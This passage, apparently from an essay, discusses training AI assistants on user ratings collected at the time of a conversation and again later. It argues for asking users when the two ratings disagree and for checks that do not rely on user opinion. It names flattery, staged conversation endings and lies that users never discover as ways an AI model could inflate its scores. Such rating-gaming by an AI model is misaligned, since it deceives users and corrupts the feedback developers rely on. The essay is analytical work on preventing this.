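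A developer could apply the same rule to the two selves, so that no amount of pleasure during a conversation made up for a poor verdict later. This would discourage flattery, at least once the user had recognized it. Also requiring every conversation to feel good at the time would be a mistake, because it would rule out the candid reply to Ruth and much of Owen's tutoring.

Another option is to ask the user when the scores disagree. Suppose a model predicts that Owen would rate the full answer 8 tonight and 4 at the end of term, and a hint 5 tonight and 7 at the end of term. Both average 6, so averaging would rank them equally and hide the conflict. The tutor could tell him that the answer is quicker and the hint will probably help him more in the exam, then let him choose. If the hint scored higher at both times, the tutor could just give him the hint.

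The tutor would still have to weigh his reply tonight against what he said he wanted at the start of term. It would also have to ask sparingly, because asking at every step would be unbearable. The predictions may not be good enough either. The best automated judge did poorly at predicting what people thought of a reply they had just read, and a rating at the end of term is presumably harder to predict.

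Disagreement between the two selves' ratings is also useful after the event. The woman who asked about a job in another city rated the conversation 8 when it ended and 5 six weeks later. An assistant could show her both ratings and ask what had changed. If she says the rents were higher than it had told her, the developer should train on the 5. If she says the conversation was tedious, the assistant can show her how she rated it at the time and ask again. If she says she now cares more about living near her parents, neither rating is a mistake, and the developer has little reason to train on the difference.

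People won't always know why their opinion changed, but even rough answers would separate cases that the two numbers don't distinguish. The developer could ask a few thousand users chosen at random and follow up with those who don't reply. It would learn more from them than from millions of hearts given by people who felt like giving one.

Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Training a model to please people at several times makes staged endings and timely reminders less effective at raising its scores, but a lie that the user never discovers works as well as before. Nozick's deceived artist would have given high ratings every day and again at the end of his life. The developer therefore also needs some checks that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as giving Owen an unfamiliar fence problem or comparing what a chatbot says about a television with the television's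 specification.
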